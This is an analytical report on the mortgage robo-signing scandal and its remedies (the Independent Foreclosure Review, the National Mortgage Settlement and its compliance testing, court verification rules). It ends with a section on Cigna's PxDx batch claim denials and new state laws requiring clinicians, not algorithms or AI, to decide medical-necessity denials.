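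The regulators' priorities may also have contributed. Bank examiners look mainly for risks to the bank, and an affidavit that sped up a foreclosure would have seemed to pose little risk until courts began to reject such affidavits.

### A warning from bankruptcy court

Congress heard evidence of unreliable paperwork more than two years before the scandal. Katherine Porter, a law professor at the University of Iowa, studied 1,733 Chapter 13 bankruptcies filed across the country in April 2006. She reported on the 1,768 proofs of claim that mortgage companies filed in these cases in her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Policing Lenders and Protecting Homeowners* (Porter, 2008).

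The law required three attachments to each claim: the note, the recorded mortgage, and an itemized list of any interest or fees. Almost 53 percent of the claims lacked at least one of them. In 43 percent, the company lumped different fees together or gave them labels that did not fit the industry's own categories. One claim included $31,273 in attorney's fees and another included $50 for a fax, and nobody objected to either. Homeowners, trustees and other creditors challenged only 67 of the 1,768 claims, or about 4 percent.

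Porter also compared each claim with the debt the homeowner had listed. The two figures differed for 95.6 percent of the loans. The claim was higher for 70.4 percent of all loans and lower for 25.2 percent. Overall, claims exceeded the homeowners' figures by a median of $1,366 and an average of $3,533. When the claim was higher, the average gap was $6,309. These averages imply an average gap of about $3,600 when the claim was lower.

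The figures show that the two sides disagreed, but not who was right. A homeowner in financial trouble may rely on an old statement and not know about the lawyer's fees and late charges added since. This would make homeowners' figures too low on average even if every company's claim were correct. Porter correctly argued that the gaps were too large to come from a single late charge or inspection, but several months of interest and legal fees could easily add up to $1,366.

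The typical gap Porter found was still well above the differences of less than $500 that the bank examiners later found. The examiners had compared the servicer's documents with the servicer's records, while Porter compared them with what the borrower believed. Her method could pick up errors in the records, but it also picked up borrowers' mistakes. Separating the two would have required checking the claims against receipts and loan contracts, which the missing attachments made difficult.

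Courts occasionally did this kind of checking. In one case Porter described, Wells Fargo charged a homeowner for appraisals supposedly done in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, while the area was under an evacuation order and open only to emergency workers. The bank's own records would not have shown that anything was wrong.

### The Independent Foreclosure Review

In April 2011 the regulators ordered the 14 servicers to have outside consultants find the borrowers harmed in 2009 and 2010, so that the servicers could compensate them. The Federal Reserve later added two more companies. The Independent Foreclosure Review, as the project was called, was supposed to identify as many harmed borrowers as possible and treat similar cases alike. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) describes how the review worked and why it struggled to do either.

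The servicers proposed and paid the consultants. Regulators vetted each firm for independence, and the OCC dismissed one in May 2012 because it doubted that the firm was independent. A consultant had some reason to find few errors, since each one could cost its client money. It also had a reason to work slowly, because a longer review would bring in more fees.

Cases entered the review in two ways. Servicers sent letters and ran advertisements inviting borrowers to request a review, and after three deadline extensions they had received more than 510,000 requests, including some duplicates. The consultants selected roughly 300,000 more files themselves. They had to include every case in a few high-risk groups, such as military borrowers and completed foreclosures on people in bankruptcy, and could sample the others.

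A single file could contain 50 documents and more than 2,000 pages. The consultants turned the law and the servicer's obligations into lists of yes-or-no questions; one list had about 2,600 questions and another had 16,000. A full review took as long as 50 hours, which is 2,500 times the 72 seconds that Stephan had for each document. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the consultants examined the whole foreclosure, including fees and loan modifications, and many files received only a partial review.

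The consultants also had to work out the rules as they went along. Regulators issued 29 joint pieces of guidance in about 17 months, and each could require the consultants to rewrite questions, retrain reviewers and redo files. One servicer had used 40 loan modification programs. Law firms advising the consultants drew up their own lists of state foreclosure requirements and often disagreed about what the law meant.

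The sampling had a more basic flaw. Regulators told consultants to aim for 95 percent confidence and a margin of 3 percentage points, but did not say what error rate to expect. Eight of the 14 reviews assumed a rate of zero, three assumed 3 percent and three assumed 10 percent. Assuming zero was odd, since the regulators had ordered the review because they had already found errors.

The error rate a consultant expected determined how many files it read. If 3 percent of loans contain an error, the chance of drawing 100 loans and finding no errors is 0.97 to the 100th power, or about 5 percent. A consultant who reads 100 files and finds no errors can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 percent. If even one error turns up, 100 files are no longer enough to support that conclusion. A consultant who expects a rate of 10 percent, and wants to measure it to within 3 points,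 needs between three and four times as many files.

Some consultants sampled about 100 loans from each group, while others sampled about 370. GAO described one consultant that would investigate a group further after finding a single error and another that would do so only after finding five. A harmed borrower's chance of being identified could therefore depend on which consultant the servicer had hired.

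The regulators also had no good way to tell when a consultant had found enough harmed borrowers. GAO suggested taking a random sample of all of a servicer's eligible loans. If the sample indicated that 5,000 borrowers had been harmed and the consultant had identified 2,000, about 3,000 would remain to be found. Most consultants planned a sample of this kind, but they had not designed it to measure the overall error rate, and its size ranged from about 100 loans to about 6,500. Federal Reserve staff expected consultants to keep sampling until they found no more errors, but GAO pointed out that this would not show that the consultants had found most of the errors.

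### Error rates from zero to 24 percent

By August 2012 the consultants had cost $1.7 billion, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014). At the end of that year, the consultants for the servicers that settled first had finished about 14 percent of their planned reviews. If the same share of the more than 800,000 files due for review was finished, the cost was about $15,000 per finished file, although some of the money went to setting up the process and to unfinished files.

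Among the finished files, 6.5 percent contained an error that had harmed the borrower financially. The rates for individual servicers varied enormously. GAO published them for 11 companies without saying which was which:

| Servicer | Planned reviews finished | Finished files with financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | no data |
| B | 1.6% | 0% |
| C | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| D | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| E | 4.2% | 0% |
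| F | 25.9% | 6.3% |
| G | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| H | 27.1% | 1.2% |
| I | 22.3% | 0.6% |
| J | 26.1% | 3.3% |
| K | 57.3% | 23.9% |

Servicer K had by far the most complete review and the highest error rate. Its consultant had finished reviewing almost all the sampled files and found harm in 15.6 percent of the completed foreclosures and 26.7 percent of those still in progress. K may have been an unusually bad servicer, or its consultant may have been unusually strict. The consultants also sampled more heavily from groups of loans they considered risky, so even K's figures do not give the rate for all its borrowers.

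The rates depended heavily on which files a consultant finished first. At servicer G, consultants found harm in about a quarter of the completed foreclosures they sampled, but in less than 1 percent of those where the borrower had asked for a review. But at servicer F, the rate was 2.6 percent for the sampled files and 18.2 percent for the files borrowers had asked to have reviewed.

The 6.5 percent rate would mean about 286,000 harmed borrowers among the 4.4 million who later qualified for payments. Servicer I's rate would mean about 26,000, and servicer K's more than a million. None of these is a sound estimate, and the review never produced one. Even a reliable figure would not have shown how many people wrongly lost their homes, because an improper fee also counted as financial harm.

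### Payments without findings

In January 2013 the regulators ended the review for 13 servicers, and that summer they ended it for two more, Ally and EverBank. The OCC thought finishing would take at least another one to two years, and the consultants expected to charge at least $2 billion more. Regulators expected the compensation to be small by comparison. Instead, the 15 companies agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash to nearly everyone who had been eligible and to provide $6 billion in help to avoid foreclosure.

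Borrowers as a group probably benefited from the cash settlement. Using the 6.5 percent error rate, the OCC had estimated that they would receive $1.2 billion if the review were completed. GAO calculated that they would have received about $3.7 billion even if every servicer had been as bad as servicer K. The settlement may have benefited the servicers too, since GAO estimated that two more years of reviews, including compensation, would cost about $5.4 billion.

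For most servicers, the regulators sorted borrowers for payment into 11 categories, ranked by how serious an error would have been if one had occurred. Each servicer's computers put every borrower in the highest category that matched the data, and employees were generally not allowed to read files and use their judgment. The largest category was 1.2 million people whose requests for a loan modification had been approved. They received between $300 and $500 each. Borrowers who had asked for a review generally received twice as much as others in their category.

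Borrowers could therefore receive a check without having been harmed, and those who had been seriously harmed could receive less than a review would have awarded. Borrowers did keep their right to sue. The payment process was also more honest than the affidavits, because nobody claimed to have examined each case. But GAO criticized the regulators for not telling borrowers which category they were in or why.

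Poor data made the results even more arbitrary. Of the 13 servicers that settled first, at least five lacked the information to sort some of their borrowers into categories, so regulators told them to use the highest category they could not rule out. One servicer had to do this for about 74 percent of its borrowers. GAO gave the example of a service member whose house was sold in foreclosure without any violation of the military protections. That person would have received $300, $3,000 or $125,000, depending on the servicer.

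The $6 billion in other help was worth less than it sounds. A servicer that modified a loan with a $235,000 balance could count the full amount toward its target, however small the change. Four of the seven servicers that GAO interviewed expected to reach their targets through existing programs. At 13 of the companies, 41 percent of the borrowers already had a completed foreclosure by the end of 2011.

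### Service members and borrowers who were not in default

The clearest cases of wrongly taken homes involved people in the military. The Servicemembers Civil Relief Act restricts foreclosure on active-duty members who took out their loans before their service began, even if they are behind on payments. In May 2011 the Justice Department settled cases against two servicers, Saxon and BAC Home Loans Servicing, which it accused of foreclosing on active-duty members without the required court orders. Consultants later found that some servicers had not checked borrowers' military status before starting foreclosures.

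These violations were easier to establish than most. A reviewer needed the dates of the loan, the military service and the foreclosure. The service dates were available from outside the servicer's files. One consultant told GAO that these reviews were likely to be fairly consistent, partly because the regulators' guidance was clear.

About 1,200 borrowers received the maximum payment of $125,000, and about 1,100 of them were eligible for the military protections. Some of the 1,100 may not have been harmed, because a servicer could put all its eligible service members in the top category without reviewing their files. But 12 of the 13 servicers that settled first had consultants review files in at least some of the most serious categories, so the maximum payments probably reflect real violations more closely than the smaller ones do.

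The other 100 or so were probably borrowers who lost their homes without being in default, since that was the other group entitled to the highest payment. This is a tiny number among more than four million, and it supports the banks' claim that they rarely foreclosed on people who were paying. But the servicers' own data determined who was considered for this category. If the computer wrongly showed borrowers as behind, as it did the Wilsons, their files might never have reached a reviewer.

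### Reconstructing what nobody recorded

The review was slow partly because it covered so much, and missing records made it harder. Stephan had kept no log of what he signed, and most servicers could not show how the figures in an affidavit had been linked to their records when someone signed it. Many had left documents with their law firms, and bank examiners had already struggled to assemble complete files in 2010.

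In March 2012 regulators told the consultants to treat a missing key document as a servicer error. The regulators put off deciding what the borrower should receive, because a missing document does not show whether the borrower was harmed. Some consultants waited for further instructions, while others made preliminary guesses or asked their lawyers to look for precedents.

Keeping a record at the time would have cost little by comparison. If a signer had saved a dated copy of the payment history with the affidavit and noted which figures she had compared, a later reviewer could have repeated her check in minutes. This would not have exposed mistakes in the database, but the copy would have shown which payments the servicer was counting when it went to court, even if the servicer later changed or replaced the database. Federal rules that took effect in 2014 require servicers to keep records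 in a way that lets them assemble a loan's file within five days.

OneWest was the only servicer to continue its review, which covered some of its 192,000 eligible borrowers. In April 2014, three years after regulators ordered the reviews, the OCC still expected OneWest to pay later that year the borrowers it had harmed.

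## Settlements and new rules for signing

Regulators ordered the Independent Foreclosure Review so that people would be compensated for past errors. They also worked with state attorneys general and courts to change how servicers would produce sworn documents in future. The remedies included some measures to make the signer's task more honest, give each signer fewer cases, check the signers' work, help borrowers object, and penalize failures more heavily. Most of the effort went into checking the signers' work, and nobody limited how many foreclosures a servicer could start.

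### The April 2011 orders

On April 13, 2011, federal regulators published consent orders against the 14 largest servicers. In a consent order, a company agrees to make changes without admitting the regulator's findings. The OCC (2011) acted against eight national banks, and the Federal Reserve (2011) against ten parent companies whose businesses serviced nearly $6.8 trillion in mortgages. Both also acted against LPS and the mortgage registry MERS.

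Citibank, which serviced 4 million loans, agreed to the terms in the OCC's *Consent Order* (2011). It had 60 days to submit a program to ensure accurate sworn statements and adequate staffing. It had to review workloads within 90 days and then twice a year. It also had to keep a clear record, for later reviewers, of where each fact in an affidavit came from. Most servicers had been unable to show this in 2010.

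The order was weaker on pay because it let Citibank keep rewarding its law firms for foreclosure volume and speed. Citibank had to consider accuracy too, and could not base the firms' fees "solely" on volume or speed.

The orders contained no fines, although the Federal Reserve said it planned to impose some. The FDIC (2011), which had taken part in the examinations, called the orders "only a first step" and said there was evidence of some wrongful foreclosures.

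### GMAC a year after the deposition

GMAC's parent, Ally, was among the companies under order. By then GMAC had hired more staff and added training. ProPublica obtained an organization chart from spring 2011 that showed two document execution teams of 13 people each. If all 26 signed, and the total was still 400 documents a day, each person would have had about half an hour per document, compared with Jeffrey Stephan's 72 seconds. Some of them probably did other work, but even a few extra signers would have allowed much more time for each document.

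The signers' checks had changed less. Thomas Cox said the new signers looked at figures from GMAC's database and double-checked the arithmetic. He considered this insufficient. GMAC replied that reviewing its computerized records was enough for an affidavit.

GMAC also kept foreclosing based on mortgage assignments that Stephan had signed. A spokeswoman, Gina Proia, said that the signer of an assignment needs authority but does not need to know any particular facts. This is reasonable, since an assignment transfers a right and, unlike an affidavit, is not a sworn statement of facts. But Stephan did not always have that authority. On July 7, 2010, a month after Cox questioned him, he signed an assignment as an officer of Ameriquest, a lender that had gone out of business in 2007. The assignment's effective date was in August 2005. GMAC admitted to ProPublica that Stephan could not sign for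 Ameriquest, but it still planned to obtain the authority and foreclose.

In June 2011, two months after Ally's consent order, GMAC lacked an assignment for another loan from a defunct lender. To fill the gap, an employee proposed filing a sworn statement that the assignment had existed and been lost, although no one had ever made one. It is unclear whether GMAC filed the statement.

### The National Mortgage Settlement

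In February 2012, five banks agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Settlement Points to National Servicing Standards*. The banks were Ally, Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, and Oklahoma was the only state that did not join. The deal settled civil claims but left authorities free to bring criminal charges, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Landmark $25 Billion Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court*.

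Less than half of the $25 billion was cash. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Consent Judgment* (2012) required Bank of America to provide about $2.4 billion in cash, $7.6 billion in help to borrowers and $948 million in refinancing, so cash made up just over a fifth of its share. About $1.5 billion of the banks' combined cash was for people who had lost their homes to foreclosure from 2008 through 2011.

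The banks helped borrowers largely by reducing their debts, and earned credit for this by a formula. A bank usually got a dollar of credit for each dollar it forgave on a loan it owned. It got 45 cents for each dollar forgiven on a loan owned by investors, so it could meet part of its obligation at the investors' expense.

The settlement's rules for affidavits were more detailed than the 2011 orders. A signer needed personal knowledge, but could get it by reviewing the servicer's records if the law of evidence allowed this. This standard was close to the minimum Adam Levitin had described to Congress, and less than Cox wanted. If one person did not know everything in an affidavit, the servicer had to use separate affidavits. Under this rule, Karen Belcher, who looked up the figures at Chase, could have sworn to them herself, and there would have been no reason for Beth Cottrell to do it.

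Signers had to sign by hand, date their signatures and certify in writing that they had received training. Servicers had to keep records of what their notaries notarized. They also had to employ enough people and give them "reasonable time" to prepare and verify each document, though the settlement did not define the term. They could not pay employees or vendors for volume in ways that encouraged "undue haste." Neither this ban nor the 2011 orders clearly ended the flat fees law firms received per case.

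The servicer had to replace a robo-signed affidavit and notify the borrower if the case was still awaiting judgment. When the court had already ruled but the house had not been sold, the servicer generally only had to send a notice before going ahead.

The settlement also gave borrowers more information they could use to contest a foreclosure. At least 14 days before sending a loan to a foreclosure lawyer, the servicer had to send the borrower an account summary and the facts supporting its right to foreclose. Borrowers could also ask for their payment history and a copy of the note. This was potentially the most useful change, because a borrower can compare a payment history with bank statements. But few borrowers contest a foreclosure. ProPublica reported that GMAC told the New Jersey Supreme Court that borrowers had contested only about 4 percent of more than 4,000 cases there.

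### Testing against an error threshold

Joseph Smith, the settlement's monitor, had to determine whether the banks obeyed 304 servicing standards. He described the method when he reported his first years' results in *Oversight Update* (Smith, 2013). The settlement condensed the standards into 29 tests. Each quarter, a group inside each bank but separate from its mortgage operations drew a random sample of loans for each test and counted the errors. An outside firm working for Smith then rechecked part of the sample.

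A servicer failed if its error rate exceeded a set threshold, usually 5 percent. It then had to fix the cause and compensate the borrowers in the sample who had suffered material harm. If Smith judged the error widespread, the servicer also had to find and compensate other harmed borrowers. A court could fine the servicer up to $1 million only if it failed the same test again soon after completing its corrective plan. For repeated, widespread failures on wrongful sales, loan modification denials or affidavits, the maximum fine was $5 million, a small sum for a bank that had just agreed to an $11 billion settlement.

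The test for affidavits of indebtedness was lenient about errors in the amount owed. Testers compared each affidavit with the servicer's system of record and ignored any overstatement of up to $99 or 1 percent of the total debt, whichever was greater. An affidavit for a $200,000 debt could therefore overstate it by $2,000 without counting as an error. In 2010, bank examiners had typically found differences of less than $500, so many affidavits from the robo-signing years would have passed this part of the test.

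It was harder to test whether signers knew what they were swearing to. The testers had to decide whether the sample as a whole showed "systemic issues" with personal knowledge or notarization. Once a year, they also checked that the servicer had written policies to ensure that signers read affidavits before signing. GMAC's failed 2006 directive might well have satisfied the annual check.

A more promising test checked whether the servicer had credited incoming payments to the right account and in the right amount. If the testers looked at the original payments, they could find errors in the database before anyone copied them into an affidavit.

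The banks failed ten tests between July 2012 and June 2013:

| What the test checked | Error threshold | Who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower was behind, and the letter sent before foreclosure was accurate | 5% | Bank of America, Citi, Chase |
| Servicer reported missing loan modification documents within five days | 5% | Citi, Wells Fargo, Bank of America |
| Servicer decided on loan modifications and sent denials on time | 10% | Chase |
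| Servicer reported missing documents for a short sale (a sale for less than the debt) on time | 5% | Citi |
| Servicer canceled unneeded insurance and refunded the premiums on time | 5% | Chase |
| Amounts in bankruptcy affidavits were correct | 5% | Bank of America |

The insurance test covered the kind of charge that had led HSBC's records to list Niles and Angela Taylor as behind on their payments. Chase refunded premiums to more than 2,000 borrowers.

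Only one of the ten failures involved sworn statements, and Bank of America's internal group did not initially report it. The bank would have passed, but Smith's outside firm asked for more information about its bankruptcy affidavits, and the group then retested them and found too many wrong amounts.

Borrowers were less satisfied than the test results might suggest. In about a year, Smith received 112,419 complaints through the servicers' executive offices, which handled complaints forwarded by elected officials. Many were about loan modifications, inaccurate account information or difficulty reaching one responsible employee. In response, he negotiated four more tests.

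### Green Tree and Ocwen

Ally's mortgage business went bankrupt in 2012, and the servicers Ocwen and Green Tree bought most of its GMAC portfolio and took on its duties under the settlement. Green Tree failed eight tests in the last quarter of 2013, the first time it took them, according to the Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight's *Compliance Report Snapshot* (2014). Two of those tests concerned the accuracy of its bankruptcy filings. The other servicers passed every test in the second half of that year.

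Ocwen's clean record came into question in May 2014, when an employee told Smith that the company's internal testers were not independent. The employee claimed that Ocwen was choosing the loan files itself instead of drawing a statistical sample, according to American Banker's *Ocwen Fails Loan Mod Compliance Test in Mortgage Settlement*.

Smith hired another firm, McGladrey, whose staff spent about 12,400 hours repeating the tests he considered most at risk. In *Ocwen Compliance Update*, Smith (2015) reported one serious discrepancy, in the test of whether Ocwen promptly told borrowers about missing loan modification documents. Ocwen's testers had found a passing error rate of 3.73 percent in early 2014, but McGladrey found 11.86 percent.

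The other results were close. On one test, Ocwen's group had reported a failure, but McGladrey found that Ocwen had passed by a single loan. This makes it less likely that the group routinely hid errors, but it had missed a failure that affected people trying to keep their homes. Smith accepted the group's work again only after Ocwen replaced the executive in charge and reorganized the staff.

The tests had also missed wrong dates on Ocwen's letters to borrowers, which New York's financial regulator objected to in October 2014. Ocwen traced the errors to a programming mistake and poor supervision of its printing and mailing vendors. The letters affected seven of Smith's tests, several of which measured whether Ocwen had met deadlines. A tester who relies on a letter's date cannot tell whether the letter was late if that date is wrong. Ocwen paid $150 million to settle with the New York regulator,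 according to DSNews, far more than the monitor's tests could have cost it.

### Putting a name on the filing

Courts could act on their own authority, and they usually did so by making a particular person vouch for the case. In February 2010, months before the banks halted foreclosures, the Florida Supreme Court required lenders to verify every residential foreclosure complaint, which meant that someone had to swear to its contents. It acted on the advice of the task force that James Kowalski had addressed. The court wanted lenders to investigate, before suing, whether they had the right to enforce the note, and wanted trial judges to have more power to punish false claims.

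The person verifying the complaint had to declare, under penalty of perjury, that he or she had read it and that its facts were true "to the best of my knowledge and belief." The first requirement was an improvement, since a signer who had not read the complaint would now be lying about a simple fact. The second was weaker, and GMAC's lawyer had relied on the same phrase in the *Granda* bankruptcy case to argue that an unchecked affidavit was not false.

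Homeowners' lawyers pushed for a broader reading of the rule, but Florida's appeals courts repeatedly declined to go beyond its wording, according to Burr & Forman's *Florida Appellate Courts Refuse to Read More Into Rule 1.110(b)* (2013). They did enforce the rule as written. In one case, the Florida District Court of Appeal (2015) held that a trial judge should have dismissed a complaint that nobody had verified, though the lender could refile it.

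A Florida court ruled in 2020 that a lender may have an agent verify a foreclosure complaint (Jimerson Birr, *Residential Mortgage Foreclosure Action Requires Verified Complaint*, 2020). This was probably unavoidable, since mortgage trusts have no staff. But it means the person swearing to the complaint may again be a servicer's employee who knows only what is in the database.

An order from the New York Courts (2010) required the lender's lawyer to affirm that the papers in a foreclosure case were complete and accurate. It took effect on October 20, 2010, and applied to both pending and new cases. Even after a judgment, the lawyer had to file the affirmation five business days before the auction. The lawyer had to rely on communication with the lender's representative, a personal inspection of the papers and "other diligent inquiry," according to the form quoted in *Citimortgage, Inc. v.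 McGee*. The lawyer also had to correct the affirmation if new facts came to light.

New York's affirmation requirement was much better suited to the failures in the Taylor case. Lorraine Doyle had filed without asking HSBC anything, but a New York lawyer could not truthfully sign the affirmation without contacting the client. Some judges enforced the requirement strictly. In February 2011, a Brooklyn judge gave LaSalle Bank's lawyer 60 days to file an affirmation or have the foreclosure dismissed for good (New York Courts (2011)).

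New filings by clients of Steven J. Baum's law firm, which had handled about 40 percent of New York's foreclosures, dropped considerably after the order. The firm argued in court that the requirement was unconstitutional. The drop suggests that many cases were not ready to file, since the affirmation should have required little extra work if the firm's papers were in order and its lawyers were already talking to their clients. The drop could also mean that lawyers with sound cases were afraid to personally guarantee someone else's records.

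An appeals court later upheld the order for cases begun before August 30, 2013, when a state statute took effect, according to the New York Appellate Digest.

### Rules that outlasted the settlement

The settlement's servicing standards expired after three and a half years. In the last quarter of testing, July through September 2015, Bank of America, Chase, Citi, Wells Fargo and Ditech (formerly Green Tree) passed every test they took. In *Original Servicers' Final Compliance Update*, Smith (2016) noted that Ocwen and SunTrust, which had separate settlements, would remain under supervision.

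The five departing servicers still had to follow the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's general rules for mortgage servicers, which took effect in January 2014. According to the GAO, the rules require servicers to have procedures for giving courts accurate and timely information. They also restrict dual tracking, in which a servicer pursues a foreclosure while considering the same borrower for a loan modification. In April 2013, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had told the banks they supervised to review each foreclosure before completing it.

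A review just before the sale comes late, but it can catch changes since the affidavit was signed months earlier, such as the new bankruptcy filings and approved loan modifications that examiners found in a few files in 2010.

Unlike the settlement, the federal rules have no expiration date, but they lack an outside monitor who publishes each company's results every few months.

### Better review or fewer foreclosures

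Foreclosures fell nationwide as the housing market recovered, so signers would have had more time for each document even without new rules. Smith's results cannot fully separate the effect of the rules from the effect of fewer foreclosures, because he had no comparable tests from before 2012 and no group of similar servicers exempt from the settlement.

Green Tree's results are some evidence that lighter workloads alone were not enough for servicers to pass the tests. Foreclosures had already fallen well below their peak nationally when it failed eight tests, while the large banks, already tested several times, passed them all. Less than two years later, under a new name, Green Tree passed all 30 tests it took. However, it had recently absorbed part of GMAC's portfolio before the failures, which may have made its early results unusually bad. Foreclosures also kept falling as it improved,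 so lighter workloads may have helped.

Ocwen's plan to correct its late notices included hiring about 175 full-time employees, reporting daily on late letters and removing a processing step that had delayed loan files. Unlike GMAC's 2006 directive, the plan dealt with staffing. But Ocwen hired those employees between January and November 2014, so Smith's publication of the failed test in 2015 cannot explain the hiring.

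Ocwen's plan also concerned deadlines and letters, which were easy to test. It is much harder to tell whether signers began reading their affidavits. The published scorecards show servicers passing the affidavit tests, but a servicer could pass with accurate figures and a good written policy.

Lenders argued that the new rules did little but delay justified foreclosures. Berkman Henoch's *Continuing Strange Burden Of The Attorney Affirmation* criticizes a 2012 New York decision that required an affirmation near the end of a case, although no such requirement existed when the lender applied for judgment. The firm regarded the affirmation as one of many "ministerial requirements" that trip up lenders.

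The best support for this argument is the examiners' finding, repeated in the OCC's *News Release 2011-47* (2011), that the borrowers in their sample were in serious default. Ocwen's results from early 2014 also support it. Its testers classed 0.29 percent of sampled foreclosure sales as errors, which was probably one loan in about 345, and McGladrey found none. If nearly all foreclosures are justified, most borrowers whose cases a new rule delays will lose their homes anyway.

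Delay can also hurt the borrowers who might have kept their homes. In New York, mediation could not begin until the lender's lawyer filed the affirmation, and interest and fees accumulated in the meantime. On a $200,000 loan at 6 percent, each month of waiting would add about $1,000 in interest. A borrower trying to catch up on missed payments would be further behind by the time mediation began.

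However, the low error rates come largely from comparing foreclosures with servicers' own records, and they do not cover every harm. Bank of America's bankruptcy affidavits failed a test that allowed errors of $50 or 3 percent, whichever was greater, in up to one affidavit in 20. Even borrowers in default need the amount to be right, because it determines what they must pay to keep the house.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to the timing of particular rules. New York could have let mediation start while the lawyer was still checking the papers, and required the affirmation only before a judge ruled against the homeowner. The lawyer would have had to make the same inquiry, but the borrower could have started mediation without waiting for it.

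## People approving the decisions of algorithms and AI agents

Jeffrey Stephan had about 72 seconds for each foreclosure document. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through a system called PxDx, according to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in March 2023. The doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, which at that rate took about 100 hours in total.

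### Claims denied in batches

PxDx stands for "procedure to diagnosis." When a doctor bills Cigna for a test, the claim carries one code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's software checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those that justify the procedure. If it is, Cigna pays; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

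Former employees said the directors never saw the patients' records and rejected the claims in batches with an electronic signature. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The patient then got a letter, signed by a doctor, saying the care was not medically necessary.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A nurse usually screened the claim first, and former executives said the whole process could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna therefore saved money by paying for cheap tests rather than reviewing the claims. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built PxDx, said the system let the company reject such claims without that expense.

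In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated internally that this would lead to about 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a proper review cost a few hundred dollars, it would have used up the entire saving, and the plan would have made financial sense only if the doctors signed the denials without one.

Cigna also counted the denials, and every month the medical directors received a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. Cheryl Dopke denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

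Dopke's name was on the letter denying Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, coverage for a $350 blood test. Van Terheyden's doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency because of pain in his bones, and the test confirmed it. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a patient would be unlikely to have such a record before being tested. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

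If Dopke handled the Cigna denial as the former employees described, she signed it without really reviewing it. The doctor who heard the appeal did make a judgment, but a bad one, so requiring a real review would have fixed only the first problem.

### Cigna's reply

The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* calls PxDx a simple way to pay doctors faster. According to the company, the system covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. The review happens after treatment, and a doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim. Most patients owe nothing extra after a denial, because doctors in Cigna's network are not supposed to bill them for it. The company also says that PxDx only matches codes and uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence.

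Much of this is reasonable. If the 94 percent figure applied in early 2022, 300,000 denials would mean that PxDx checked about five million claims in two months. Nobody needs a doctor to approve the millions that match, and many of the mismatches were probably typing errors. Whether a lookup table counts as an algorithm also makes little difference, since the doctor's role is the same either way.

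Cigna's reply is weaker on what its doctors did. It says its medical directors "review the claims where codes don't match," but Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed them. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information about the patient, so a director who wanted to check one would first have had to find the records. Cigna could have avoided the problem by telling patients that its software had found a mismatch and that no doctor had looked at the case, but in many states it would then have had no legal basis for denying the claim on medical grounds.

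Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Across the industry, insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2 percent of them, according to federal data reported by PBS. As with foreclosures, so few people contested the decisions that an insurer could lose most of the appeals and still save money.

### "Pushes the button"

Cigna customers sued the insurer in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that one had, since a director approved every denial. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna was reading the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical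 director pushes the button," which the plain words of the plan did not allow. He added that, as alleged, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

Drozd's ruling settles, for this case, that a doctor's click is not enough if the customers' account proves correct. It does not establish what the doctors did, because he had to assume at this stage that the account was true.

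Three of the six customers lost their claims about PxDx because they could not show that the system had handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a particular kind of letter and that none existed for these three, and they had no evidence to the contrary. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, insurers have in some cases denied using an algorithm on the plaintiffs' claims, and it can be hard to prove them wrong. Even Randall Rentsch, who did get a PxDx letter, said he learned what PxDx was from ProPublica's article.

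In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm." It also noted that Drozd had dismissed the customers' direct claims for unpaid benefits. That left the claims about how Cigna handled cases, including breach of its duty to follow the plans.

According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), a court filing by both sides' lawyers, two plaintiffs remained by August 2026. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had begun questioning its employees under oath, sharing the testimony with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. The plaintiffs proposed to ask in late October for permission to sue on behalf of all affected customers. The court had scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027, more than four years after the plaintiffs sued.

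### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California law already allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and the customers relied on that rule. *California SB 1120* (2024) extended the state's rules to AI and still requires a professional to make such denials. According to Proskauer's *This new year California imposes guardrails on the use of AI*, AI tools may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, or base a determination only on data about groups of patients.

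An Arizona statute describes the doctor's task most clearly. Before an insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary, its medical director must "individually review the denial" and use independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. The law also covers requests for approval before treatment, and it took effect on July 1, 2026, according to the Arizona House of Representatives. It rules out rejecting 50 claims with one click. But it sets no minimum review time and does not say which records the director must open, so an insurer might try to comply by having the director click through the 50 denials one at a time.

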